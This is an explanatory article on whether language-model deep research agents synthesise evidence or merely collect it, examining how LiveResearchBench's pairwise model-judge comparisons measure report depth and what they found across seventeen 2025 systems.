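# Deep searching and deep research: whether language model agents synthesise evidence or only collect it

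## What research agents do, and how synthesis differs from collection

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer or a report over many steps, mostly without a person's help. In commercial products, this is usually called deep research. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, trace these products back to late 2024, when Google launched one. OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI soon after.

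According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they want, approves or edits a research plan, and can watch the run and interrupt it. The agent then produces a structured report with citations. A run takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026). Google's developer documentation for its *Gemini Deep Research agent* lists about 80 search queries and a cost of one to three dollars for a typical task, up to 160 queries and three to seven dollars for a large one, and a time limit of one hour.

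A report of this kind can cite a source for every statement and still only repeat what each source says. People disagree about whether agents do more than this, and part of the disagreement is about what terms such as "synthesis" mean.

### From a question to a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent to three tools: search, fetch and stop. At each step, the agent picks its next action based on a history of the user's question, its own earlier actions and everything its tools have returned. Search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. Fetch returns the full content of one page. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it picks stop. The pages then form a pool of evidence D, and the model f uses D and the question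 q to write a report r = f(q, D).

This is a loop because later searches depend on earlier results. The agent reads, finds a gap and searches again, which is how *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes Google's product. Older systems for retrieval-augmented generation typically fetch some passages once and have the model answer from them. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds memory management to the three-tool picture. A long run gathers more text than the model can usefully handle at once, so the system has to store, update and prune its findings as it goes.

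In the scheme of Yu and colleagues, the only named step where an agent could compare its sources is the final writing step. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) lists more actions: plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise. Searching and reading bring in outside text, while planning, analysing and synthesising produce the agent's own notes, which join the evidence and shape the next step. An agent that notices halfway through that two studies conflict can still search for the reason, whereas an agent that leaves all comparison until it writes has already stopped searching. However, a step that a designer calls "synthesise" does not necessarily produce a synthesis.

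Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. Marking is easy when a task has one short answer, but a report has no answer key. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares reports. They give it a rubric, a list of requirements that it usually marks one by one as met or unmet. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, uses such lists to measure coverage, the share of the requested points that a report addresses. Its list for a question about the American market for enterprise AI services has nine items, one of which is whether the report gives the market's size for both 2024 and 2025.

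The backbone model is the language model that an agent system runs on. Wang and colleagues ran two open-source agents, Open Deep Research and Deerflow+, on the same backbone, GPT-5, so a consistent difference between them comes from the software around the model.

### Collection and synthesis

Collection is finding, selecting and arranging what sources say, without combining them to infer anything new. Synthesis is relating sources to one another to reach a supported conclusion that no single source states.

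Here is an invented example. A company asks an agent whether a four-day week would raise its output, and the agent finds three studies. The first followed firms that had volunteered for the change, and their output rose by 5%. The second was a randomised trial, in which researchers drew lots to decide which firms would switch, and it found no change in output. The third looked at a public office that adopted a four-day week but cut few hours, and there output barely moved. A report that collects might put it like this:

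> Studies of the four-day week report different results. In one group of firms that chose to take part, output rose by 5%. A randomised trial found no change. In a public office that cut few hours, output barely changed.

A report that synthesises might use the same three studies like this:

> The results conflict less than they seem to. The 5% gain comes from firms that volunteered, and firms tend to volunteer when they expect a change to suit them. The trial assigned firms by lot, and the gain disappeared. The public office hardly shortened its week, so its result isn't evidence either way. A company with no special reason to expect a gain should plan for unchanged output, since the 5% is at best a guide to firms like the volunteers.

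Both paragraphs report the studies accurately. A judge who checked each sentence of the first paragraph against its source would find no errors, and both paragraphs would get full marks on a checklist of whether the report mentions the volunteers, the trial and the office. The second paragraph, however, adds two claims that none of the studies contains. It says that the way firms entered the studies probably explains the gap, and that the office should not be counted at all. Without the claim about the office, a reader could easily count two studies against one and reach roughly the right answer for a bad reason.

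Some sentences look like synthesis but aren't. "The evidence is mixed, and effects depend on context" refers to all three studies but states no conclusion. "The volunteers gained because morale improved" states a conclusion, but an unsupported one, because no study in the example measured morale. A supported conclusion can still be wrong. If the trial was too small to detect a 5% gain, the second paragraph relies on it too heavily, and a better version would give the trial's size.

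Writers on research agents often use "synthesis" more loosely than this. *QUEST* (2026), which introduces a family of open models for deep research, uses "report synthesis" for combining information from diverse sources into a coherent, well-structured and readable report. A longer version of the first paragraph about the four-day week would meet that definition. So a developer who says that an agent synthesises may mean only that it merges many sources into one text.

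### Three meanings of the contrast

Deep search is long, multi-step searching for particular facts or sources. Deep research is searching followed by a report that should analyse what the agent found. Papers draw the line between the two in different places, so a claim that is true under one definition can be false under another.

Yu and colleagues distinguish deep search agents from deep research agents by task. A deep search agent has to find specific information scattered across the web, while a deep research agent has to turn a large body of material into an analytical report. Both have the same three tools, but the request and the standard for success differ. A good report, on their account, must be grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources and complete. They take their deep search tasks from benchmarks such as BrowseComp, which consists of questions about obscure facts, and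 their deep research tasks from DeepResearch Bench, which consists of open-ended report assignments. OpenAI draws a similar line for its users, with quick search for questions such as how many people attended the last summer Olympics and deep research for questions such as what influences attendance at such events.

Product names do not follow this division. When Google released a new version of its Deep Research agent in December 2025, Haas and Basu Mallick reported 59.2% on BrowseComp and 66.1% on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 tasks that require exhaustive lists of answers. Both are good measures of how well an agent finds information, but they do not measure the analysis in its reports. *QUEST* treats deep search as part of deep research, counting both fact seeking and report writing among the capabilities of a deep research agent.

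Shi and colleagues also include systems that do little synthesis, because they divide deep research into three phases. In the first, agentic search, a system finds the right sources and extracts a short answer with minimal synthesis. In the second, integrated research, it writes a structured report that combines different kinds of evidence and manages conflict and uncertainty. The third, the full-stack AI scientist, adds hypotheses, experiments and criticism of existing claims. They call this "a capability trajectory rather than a value hierarchy", so a system that stays at agentic search may be just what a user needs. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also describes a spectrum, from light factual lookup to long autonomous synthesis, and adds that systems along it increasingly share one design: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise. The design therefore does not show how far along the spectrum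 a system is.

Handling conflicting results is part of integrated research, but Shi and colleagues want evaluators to check that stage for factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of key points. The paragraph that merely lists the three four-day-week studies could meet all of these criteria. Shi and colleagues add insight and coherent argument only at the AI scientist stage, so a system could do well on the tests for integrated research without ever explaining a disagreement.

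Wang and colleagues distinguish deep searching from deep research by the quality of the reports. They define deep research much as others do, as the production of comprehensive, cited reports from hundreds of live web sources. After testing 17 systems, they concluded that most were "deep searchers, not deep researchers". All 17 had received the same research tasks, and several had "deep research" in their names, so "deep searcher" is a judgement of the reports, which collect and organise information but seldom argue from it. Wang and colleagues instructed the model judges to give the lowest mark for critical evaluation to passive description and the highest to strong critique that weighs scenarios and probes limitations. For use of evidence, the lowest mark goes to reports that mention facts without connecting them to any reasoning. By these criteria, the first paragraph about the four-day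 week should score near the bottom and the second much higher.

This last meaning bears most directly on whether agents synthesise. A task label records what the user asked for, and a stage records what the system's designers were aiming at, but neither establishes what is in the report. Judgements in this last sense are also the most likely to go out of date, because a verdict on the systems of 2025 may not hold for their successors. In April 2026, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced in *Deep Research Max* that Google's agent had grown out of being "a sophisticated summarization engine", and that Google had worked on teaching it to weigh conflicting evidence. As evidence of improvement, the announcement gives win rates over the December version in an internal evaluation by experts. The experts preferred the new reports overall, which could be due to better weighing of evidence, more sources,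 or both.

### Deep research without the report

Java and colleagues divide deep research into two stages. An agent first establishes the claims that answer the question, then writes a report from them. They argue that the core of deep research is the first stage, a broad search over many concepts that takes real reasoning, and that a long report is not what defines it. The second stage is ordinary long-form text generation, which can be studied separately.

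Their definition sets two conditions, both judged by what an ideal human expert would have to do to answer the question without already knowing the answer. The first is high search intensity, which means the expert must process many units of information, each about a paragraph long. They suggest 20 units, found through at least 10 searches, as a typical threshold. The second is high reasoning intensity, which means that finding, processing or combining the units is hard enough to take the expert more than ten minutes. Finding a material from a list of its measured properties qualifies, because each search has to build on the last. Listing the papers that a conference accepted does not, because it takes little reasoning. Whether a question qualifies also depends on what is already on the web. For example, a request for every Oscar-winning film adapted from a woman's book stops being deep research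 once somebody publishes the list.

This definition makes performance easier to measure. Graders can check a list of claims against a known answer, whereas grading a report is subjective because it means judging style and substance together. Java and colleagues represent an answer as claims with supporting sub-claims. A claim scores zero if it is wrong or if all its sub-claims are wrong, so an agent that names the right material from memory but invents the source paper scores zero. They kept the definition when they presented *Characterizing Deep Research* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

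This definition does not separate collection from synthesis, although a question can require a lot of searching and little synthesis, or the reverse. It asks for hard reasoning in at least one of finding, processing and combining, so a question can qualify with almost no combining. For example, Java and colleagues count listing Oscar-winning films that have a set running time and are based on a book by a woman as deep research, but under Yu and colleagues' task division it is deep search. The two groups also disagree about GAIA, a set of multi-step questions with short answers. Yu and colleagues treat it as a source of deep search tasks, while Java and colleagues give it as an example of deep research. The definition may also exclude questions that need synthesis. The four-day-week question cannot be answered well without synthesis, but with only three studies it would probably fall short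 of 20 units of information.

Still, Java and colleagues are right that the reasoning can happen before anyone writes a sentence. Their format allows a claim such as "selection explains the 5% gain", with the design of each study as its sub-claims. Such a claim is hard to grade because there is rarely an agreed explanation of why studies disagree. Their benchmark mostly asks for things that can be checked, such as the identity of papers, materials, films and flight incidents.

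### Description as the aim

Tu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *Analytical Search* that evidence in deep research reports is "often aggregated descriptively rather than interrogated analytically". They give no measurement for this, and the claim helps their case for the rival kind of system they propose, which works towards a verifiable conclusion through explicit steps and stops when it has enough evidence. The claim is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, though it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by comparing reports.

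The two groups disagree about what sort of fault this is. Tu and colleagues think deep research aims at breadth, coverage and a readable narrative, so they expect description from such systems. Wang and colleagues think deep research includes in-depth analysis, and that most systems failed at it. OpenAI's own description of its product favours Wang and colleagues. The company tells users that deep research is for questions that need reasoning across multiple sources, and that its output often includes trade-offs and reasoning steps. A user who relies on that description to ask about the four-day week, and gets a list of three results, has not received what OpenAI offered.

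## How two reports are compared for depth of analysis

Wang and colleagues concluded that most systems are deep searchers by comparing reports in pairs. For each of LiveResearchBench's 100 tasks, two language models read a report by the system being tested alongside one by a fixed comparison system, and scored both for depth. This comparison is one of six measures in DeepEval, the suite Wang and colleagues built for the benchmark. The other five assess presentation, consistency, coverage, whether claims have citations, and whether the cited pages support them.

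A checklist suits coverage because the request specifies what the report has to contain. One task asks whether social media is good for European teenagers and requires six arguments on each side, which a judge can easily count. Criteria for good reasoning on that question are much harder to list beforehand, since two reports can both argue well and have little in common. Wang and colleagues tried several methods for each measure, checked the results against human judgement, and chose to measure depth by comparing reports.

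Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, writes the baseline report for every task. The judges are Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so one judge is also the model behind the baseline. Each judge receives the task and the two reports, labelled A and B, but not the sources. It gives each report five marks, adds them up, names a winner or declares a tie, and justifies its verdict in fewer than 80 words. It then does the same with the reports in reverse order. Each pair therefore gets four verdicts, which makes 400 for each tested system over 100 tasks.

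### What earns a high mark

The prompt defines depth as how far a report goes beyond surface description into reasoning and insight. It splits this into five dimensions and describes what deserves a 0, a 3 and a 5 on each, leaving the marks in between to the judge.

| Dimension | 0 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity of reasoning | Abstract or vague | Some ideas unpacked into mechanisms or details | Ideas consistently broken down into specific causal chains or components |
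| Multi-layered insight | Restates the surface facts | Some implications or second-order effects | Consistently explores trade-offs, deeper implications and why the findings matter |
| Critical evaluation | Passive description | Some questioning of assumptions, or a limited contrast of alternatives | Strong critique that weighs scenarios and probes limitations |
| Analytical use of evidence | Facts and examples with no link to any reasoning | Some evidence linked to the argument | Evidence consistently advances or sharpens the analysis |
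| Insight density | Mostly filler or generic phrasing | A mix of insight and filler | Highly concentrated analysis for the length |

In the four-day-week example, the paragraph that synthesises should score on granularity for explaining the 5% gain, on insight for its advice to the company, and on critical evaluation for discounting the public office. Insight density is the hardest criterion to mark for the paragraph that only lists results, because a compact list of findings has no filler but also no analysis.

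The dimensions overlap, so the five marks are not independent. For example, the remark that firms tend to volunteer when they expect a change to suit them gives a cause, criticises a study and uses evidence. Every dimension also has the same weight, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A report that hardly questions its sources, with marks of 4, 4, 1, 4 and 4, has a total of 17 and beats a report with five 3s, which has a total of 15.

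None of the five dimensions requires a report to relate its sources to one another. A report that synthesises should do well on several of them, but so could one based on careful reasoning from a single good study. A high mark for depth is therefore evidence of analysis in general, and only indirectly of synthesis.

Some of the 100 tasks leave little room for analysis. One asks for the top 20 gaming monitors of 2025 by refresh rate, response time and price per inch of screen, with the three criteria weighted equally. A report that gave only the ranking would do what the user asked, but it could lose on depth to one that also discussed trade-offs.

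Wang and colleagues say in the main text that the judges gave marks from 1 to 5, but the prompt in their appendix has marks from 0 to 5 and totals from 0 to 25. The judges probably used the scale from 0, since the prompt is what they received. The difference matters little for a comparison, because the judges mark both reports in a pair on the same scale.

### What the judges must ignore

The prompt tells judges to ignore coverage, factual correctness and consistency, presentation and style, whether a reader can trace the citations, and length alone. DeepEval has separate measures for most of these. If judges counted tidy headings or broad coverage as depth, the depth result would partly repeat the other measures, and readers couldn't tell whether a system had won through better analysis or broader coverage.

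Length is not scored separately, but the prompt includes a warning that verbosity is not depth, and padding should lower the mark for insight density. The consistency measure, which deducts points for contradictions, can favour short, cautious reports because they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. In a note on the release, Wang and colleagues say they wanted to stop models from gaming the scores with "shorter or safer reports". The depth comparison helps with this because a report with little content has little analysis to mark.

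A judge that doesn't have the sources and is told to ignore errors can reward a neat but false causal chain. For instance, the unsupported claim about the volunteers' morale could raise the mark for granularity because it gives a mechanism. DeepEval's citation measures might catch the claim, but they would not change the depth verdict.

### From marks to a verdict

Judges read each pair in both orders because the order can change their verdict. Wang and colleagues took this precaution from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), by a different group, Wang, Li and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37 of them. When a much weaker chatbot replaced one of the two, the verdict changed on only 4. Newer models are also affected by order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini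 favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17.

Stronger judges are less affected by the order of the reports. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also had model judges compare reports in both orders in *CompareDR*, a benchmark of 40 research tasks. Their main judge, GPT-5.5, picked the opposite winner after a swap in about 6.5% of 6,783 judgements. On a smaller set of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two DeepEval judges, did so in about 15%. In a pilot, though, Gemini was inconsistent mainly on readability, which DeepEval excludes from depth. On questions of content, its judgements were the same in both orders 92.5% of the time.

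Averaging the two orders removes the simplest form of this bias. Suppose a judge adds b points to whichever report comes first, and would otherwise give the candidate (the report under test) c points and the baseline r. The candidate's lead is c − r + b when it comes first and c − r − b when it comes second. The average is c − r, so the bonus cancels out. If the size of the bonus depends on which report comes first, some of it remains.

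After averaging the totals over both orders and both judges, Wang and colleagues call the pair a tie if the reports differ by at most one point. Here is an invented pair:

| Reading | Candidate | Baseline | Candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one, candidate first | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Judge one, baseline first | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Judge two, candidate first | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Judge two, baseline first | 17 | 17 | 0 |
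| Average | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The candidate leads by exactly one point, so the result is a tie. Judge one's averages alone, 17 and 15.5, would have given the candidate a win. A single reading with the candidate first would have given it a wider win, 18 to 15.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why they set the margin at one point. Some margin makes sense, because Wang, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were least stable when it had scored the two answers within a point of each other, though that study used a ten-point scale. Averaging makes the margin easier to clear. If judges give whole marks, a report needs a two-point lead to win on one reading, but an average lead of 1.25 points is enough over four readings.

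### From verdicts to a win rate

The win rate leaves out ties:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

Suppose a system wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30. Excluding ties, its win rate is 40/70, or 57.1%. Another common convention counts each tie as half a win, which would give (40 + 15)/100, or 55%.

Leaving out ties exaggerates a system's distance from 50% but never changes which side of 50% it falls on. When ties count as half wins, the distance is (wins − losses) divided by twice the number of all comparisons. When ties are left out, the divisor is twice the number of decided comparisons, which is smaller. The effect is modest here but can be large. A system with 4 wins, 3 losses and 93 ties also has a win rate of 57.1% without ties, although it is practically level with the baseline. Counting ties as half wins would give it 50.5%. The results chart on Wang and colleagues' project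 page gives each system's wins and losses as percentages of the decided comparisons, so it does not show how many ties there were.

The size of a win does not count either, so a lead of 1.25 points and a lead of 12 both add one to the numerator. If a system has a win rate of 90%, the judges rated its report deeper than the baseline's in 90% of the comparisons where they could separate the two, but it may have been only slightly deeper each time.

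### Why not simply score each report?

Wang and colleagues tried the cheaper method of showing a judge one report and asking for a mark out of ten. The marks agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time on every measure they tried, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. Their conference slides put the agreement for marks from 1 to 5 at under 50%. The judges' explanations suggested that once a judge had formed a good overall impression, it rarely went through the report in detail, so it missed errors and gave inflated marks.

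Like the method they rejected, the one they chose uses numerical scores, but it also compares two reports side by side, splits depth into five dimensions, and averages over two judges and two presentation orders. Their results don't show how much each change helped.

Wu and colleagues tested comparison more directly. They made three new versions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one equally good, and had people confirm the differences. They then scored the versions using two methods. One combined separate marks with comparisons between reports, and the other turned the comparison criteria into marks from 1 to 5 for each report on its own. The method with comparisons identified 32 of the 40 improvements, while the method using only separate marks identified 6. The method with comparisons was only slightly better at identifying the worse versions, with 19 against 14.

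This supports Wang and colleagues' choice, though less strongly for depth than the totals suggest. The gain from comparison was largest for readability and smaller, though still positive, for reasoning. Wu and colleagues also set the thresholds for calling a tie on the same revisions they used for the test, which tends to inflate the results.

Comparing reports may not require an elaborate method. On 80 pairs of reports that a person had also judged, Wu and colleagues' full method matched the person's overall preference 86.25% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched it 83.75% of the time when it was simply given both reports and asked which was better. The difference is well within the margin of error.

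### How closely the judges match people

Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet as possible judges of depth. All three gave the same verdict in 78.8% of cases, and Gemini and GPT-5 agreed in 89.6%. For the human check, Wang and colleagues randomly drew 40 pairs of reports on which all three judges agreed and 40 on which they did not. A human expert read the task and both reports, then chose a winner or a tie without seeing the judges' verdicts.

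The human expert's verdict matched the judges' on 38 of the 40 pairs where the judges agreed (95%). For the 40 pairs where the judges disagreed, the expert then read each judge's verdict and reasoning and said which judge or judges they preferred. The expert preferred Gemini or GPT-5 in 37 of these 40 cases (92.5%).

In the main text, Wang and colleagues report that human experts agreed with the pair of judges 92.5% of the time, which is a generous reading. The figure covers only the pairs of reports on which the three judges disagreed, and it counts a preference for either Gemini or GPT-5 as agreement. An expert who picked one of the three judges at random would score 67%. Gemini and GPT-5 differed from each other in 10.4% of all cases, while at least one of the three judges differed in 21.2%, so about half of the disagreements were between the two judges that Wang and colleagues kept. In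 those cases, an expert who sided with either one counted as agreeing, even if the average of the two judges' marks pointed the other way.

The expert had also read the judges' reasons by then, and such reasons can be persuasive. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases where a model judge had disagreed with them about which paragraphs of a report were irrelevant. After reading the model's reasons, the experts kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the model's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. Wang and colleagues' expert read conflicting explanations rather than only one side's, but may still have chosen the most persuasive one.

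The 95% figure is better evidence because the expert gave those verdicts blind. But with 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The figure also covers only pairs on which three judges agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement rises when the systems differ clearly in quality, and most systems in Wang and colleagues' comparison lost to the baseline by a wide margin.

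The two figures give a rough minimum for how often the judges match an expert. If they match on 95% of the 78.8% of pairs where all three judges agree, they match on about 75% of all pairs, even if they are wrong about every other pair. The real figure is probably higher, but this check does not show how much higher. The check supports fairly well both the decision to drop Claude 4 Sonnet and the claim that people usually agree with the judges when the judges are unanimous.

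People often disagree when they compare reports, which limits how well any judge can do. In Hwang and colleagues' study, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs of scientific reports. That figure treats a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as a full disagreement. Giving such cases half credit raised it to 82.9%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared the verdicts of experts and a model on 10 pairs of AI-written research reports. The model matched individual experts 68% of the time, while experts matched each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model ran from 54% to 80%.

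Wu and colleagues' comparison of 80 pairs of reports comes closest to a blind test of what Wang and colleagues wanted to measure. One member of Wu's team judged every pair, overall and on separate dimensions, without seeing any machine verdicts. Their method matched the reviewer on 78.75% of pairs for reasoning and 72.5% for synthesis, which they define as integrating findings in a way that helps to answer the question. Guessing a winner would match the reviewer on at most about half the pairs. These figures don't estimate DeepEval's accuracy, because Wu and colleagues used a different judge and different criteria, but they make agreement above 90% on depth look optimistic.

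Their judge was worst at recognising ties. The reviewer called seven pairs a tie overall, and the method picked a winner in all seven. If DeepEval's judges do the same, some pairs that a person would call ties are counted as wins or losses in the win rate.

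## What the comparison found across seventeen systems

Wang and colleagues compared seventeen systems with Open Deep Research, and fifteen lost to it more often than they won. Eleven of those fifteen lost at least 93% of their decided comparisons. The eleven include the two systems with the best coverage in the study, so poor coverage can't explain all of the low scores for depth.

### The systems

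Wang and colleagues tested systems from three families in 2025. The first, a single agent with web search, is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 Opus, that can call a search tool while it answers. The second, a single-agent deep research system, such as OpenAI's o3 Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, also uses one agent but gives it more time to reason. In the third, a multi-agent deep research system, a planner typically splits the question into parts and passes them to other agents, which browse, combine findings and check them. The multi-agent systems tested were Open Deep Research, Manus, Grok-4 Heavy and Deerflow+, Wang and colleagues' repaired version of an open-source agent from ByteDance. The companies behind Manus and Grok-4 Heavy have not disclosed how those systems work.

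The paper reports 17 systems but lists 18. Seventeen have a win rate, because the eighteenth is the baseline. The coverage results also have 17 entries, but they include the baseline and omit Gemini 2.5 Flash, so only 16 systems have both figures.

Wang and colleagues chose settings to get the best performance from each system. For example, they allowed the GPT-5 models their maximum output length and let systems try again after a failed or low-quality run. They also dropped some weaker systems after a pilot. The low scores therefore probably don't come from crashes or bad luck.

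Newer models have since replaced many of these systems, so the scores below show how agents performed in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company ended developers' access to o3 Deep Research and o4-mini Deep Research on 23 July 2026. It will end their access to GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026 and to GPT-4.1 in January 2027, and it recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-5. Deep research in ChatGPT moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. The Google agents that Haas and Tadepalli announced in April 2026 run on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

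### Win rates and coverage

Coverage scores are percentages. A report passes a checklist item only if it supplies everything the item requires, and it gets no credit for stating that the data could not be found. For a question about the American electric vehicle market, one item requires a comparison of Tesla, BYD, Volkswagen's ID series and the Ford Mustang Mach-E that includes market share, production capacity and pricing in several regions. Leaving out Ford's production capacity fails the whole item, however well the report explains Tesla's position. But a report should pass if it includes all the figures, even if it draws no conclusion from them.

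The win rates in this table, which leave out ties, come from the project page of Wang and colleagues.

| System | Family | Coverage | Win rate over Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deerflow+ (GPT-5) | Multi-agent | 61.6 | 63.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Single-agent deep research | 75.8 | 55.2% |
| Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Multi-agent | 65.3 | Baseline |
| GPT-5 | Web search | 83.4 | 28.4% |
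| GPT-5 mini | Web search | 80.5 | 15.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | Single-agent deep research | 65.5 | 14.3% |
| o3 Deep Research | Single-agent deep research | 85.0 | 13.3% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Single-agent deep research | 78.6 | 7.0% |
| Grok-4 Heavy | Multi-agent | 89.3 | 6.1% |
| Grok-4 Deep Research | Single-agent deep research | 86.3 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web search | Not given | 4.0% |
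| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Web search | 46.7 | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Web search | 50.8 | 1.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Web search | 49.2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Web search | 73.1 | 0.5% |
| Manus | Multi-agent | 73.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Web search | 63.6 | 0% |
| Sonar Reasoning | Web search | 40.7 | 0% |

The two win rates of 0.5% are odd, because with 100 tasks and one verdict per task, the lowest possible win rate above zero is 1%. Wang and colleagues probably counted the two judges' verdicts separately, although their description implies that they averaged the judges' marks first. Most of the margins are too wide for this to matter. It could matter for Gemini Deep Research, but its win rate of 55.2% is too close to 50% for 100 tasks to establish that it beats the baseline, whichever way the verdicts were counted.

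A system's family is a poor guide to its depth. The multi-agent systems range from 0% to 63.3%. The median is 13.3% for single-agent deep research systems and 1% for single agents with web search, but GPT-5 with an ordinary search tool did better than four of the five single-agent deep research systems, including both of OpenAI's. However, two companies had systems in both single-agent families and no web search model newer than their deep research product, and both did better with deep research. Google's product won 55.2%, against 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and Perplexity's won 14.3%, against 2% for Sonar Reasoning Pro.

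### High coverage with little depth

Grok-4 Heavy had the best coverage, at 89.3, but won only about one in 16 of its decided comparisons. Deerflow+ had the highest win rate, but its coverage of 61.6 was slightly below that of GPT-4.1, which won no comparisons. Among the six systems with coverage above 78, none won more than 28.4% of the time, and the two with the best coverage had the lowest win rates.

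So a system can deliver nearly everything the user asked for and still write a report that the judges find shallow, as one would expect from an agent that collects evidence well but does little else. A coverage score therefore can't replace a measure of analysis, at least among systems that already cover a lot.

The four systems with the lowest coverage, though, also had low depth. The two Claude models and the two Sonar Reasoning models scored 40.7 to 50.8 on coverage, and none had a win rate above 2%. Across the 16 systems with both figures, the rank correlation between coverage and win rate is 0.42, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Systems with better coverage therefore tended to have somewhat more depth, although Grok-4 Heavy and Deerflow+ on their own would suggest the opposite.

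With so few systems, a correlation of this size is weak evidence that coverage and depth are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in ten. The result also depends on which systems are included. Removing Deerflow+ raises the correlation to 0.57, and adding the baseline with a win rate of 50% lowers it to 0.35. The order of the lowest-ranked systems is also unreliable, because eight systems won 4% or less and a few different verdicts could rearrange them.

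A positive correlation has at least two plausible explanations. First, a weak model may be worse at both finding information and analysing it. Second, some checklist items require analysis. For example, one item for a report on the history of art is whether it analyses how political, social, religious and technological factors influenced artistic development. A report that passes this item probably also earns some marks for depth.

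A report therefore seems to need moderate coverage before it can be deep, but further coverage adds little depth. This fits the results better than the idea that systems have to give up coverage to gain depth. Moderate coverage isn't enough by itself, since Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 73 for coverage and won almost nothing.

Model size may matter more for depth than for coverage. GPT-5 mini came within three points of GPT-5 on coverage but had little more than half its win rate. Similarly, o4-mini Deep Research scored 78.6 on coverage, compared with 85.0 for o3 Deep Research, but won about half as often (7.0% compared with 13.3%). A point of coverage is not equivalent to a point of win rate, so the gaps on the two measures can't be compared directly.

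More recent systems have changed the order on coverage. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents 144 research questions and checked their reports against hidden lists of facts from Wikipedia. Claude Opus 5 with web search had the highest overall coverage score, 57.0%, although Claude models had been near the bottom in Wang and colleagues' test. The older o3 Deep Research still came third, at 49.5%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, at 47.8%. The two benchmarks define coverage differently, which may explain part of the change in order. *DRBench Pro* also scores depth, meaning how far a report follows a chain of related facts. An agent could score well on depth by only collecting facts, so these scores don't update the win rates in the table.

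### GPT-5 in three systems

Three of the entries use GPT-5 as their backbone model, which makes it easier to see what the surrounding software adds. One is GPT-5 alone with a search tool, and the other two are Open Deep Research and Deerflow+.

| Measure | GPT-5 alone | Open Deep Research | Deerflow+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over Open Deep Research | 28.4% | Baseline | 63.3% |
| Coverage | 83.4 | 65.3 | 61.6 |
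| Presentation | 71.6 | 81.0 | 78.8 |
| Consistency | 68.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Claims with citations | 69.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| Average without depth | 73.1 | 73.7 | 72.9 |

Open Deep Research beat GPT-5 alone in 71.6% of decided comparisons, although the same model wrote both reports. Deerflow+ did better still against the same baseline, though nobody compared it directly with GPT-5 alone. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can write deeper reports than it does alone, since the judges considered its reports deeper when it worked with other software around it.

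Coverage was 18 points lower in Open Deep Research than for GPT-5 alone, and 22 points lower in Deerflow+. Both systems did better than GPT-5 on presentation and citations, so their averages over the four measures other than depth are almost the same as GPT-5's. The main leaderboard ranks systems by this average, so the three look about equally good there.

GPT-5 was also one of the two judges, and a model may score its own writing higher. This bias should largely cancel out here, because GPT-5 wrote all the reports. It is harder to rule out in comparisons between the baseline and another company's system.

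Open Deep Research and Deerflow+ differ from GPT-5 alone in how they plan, search and pass on what they find, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped. Wang and colleagues think coverage drops because a multi-agent run can retrieve more than 3,000 pages, far more than the model can take in at once, and loses evidence as it compresses them. They did not test this explanation. Coverage may instead drop because a model writing from condensed findings spends more of the report on argument and less on supplying every requested detail.

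Using several agents isn't enough to produce depth. The multi-agent Grok-4 Heavy won 6.1% of its comparisons, and the single-agent Grok-4 Deep Research won 5.0%. Manus lost every decided comparison. Gemini Deep Research, with a single agent, at least matched the baseline.

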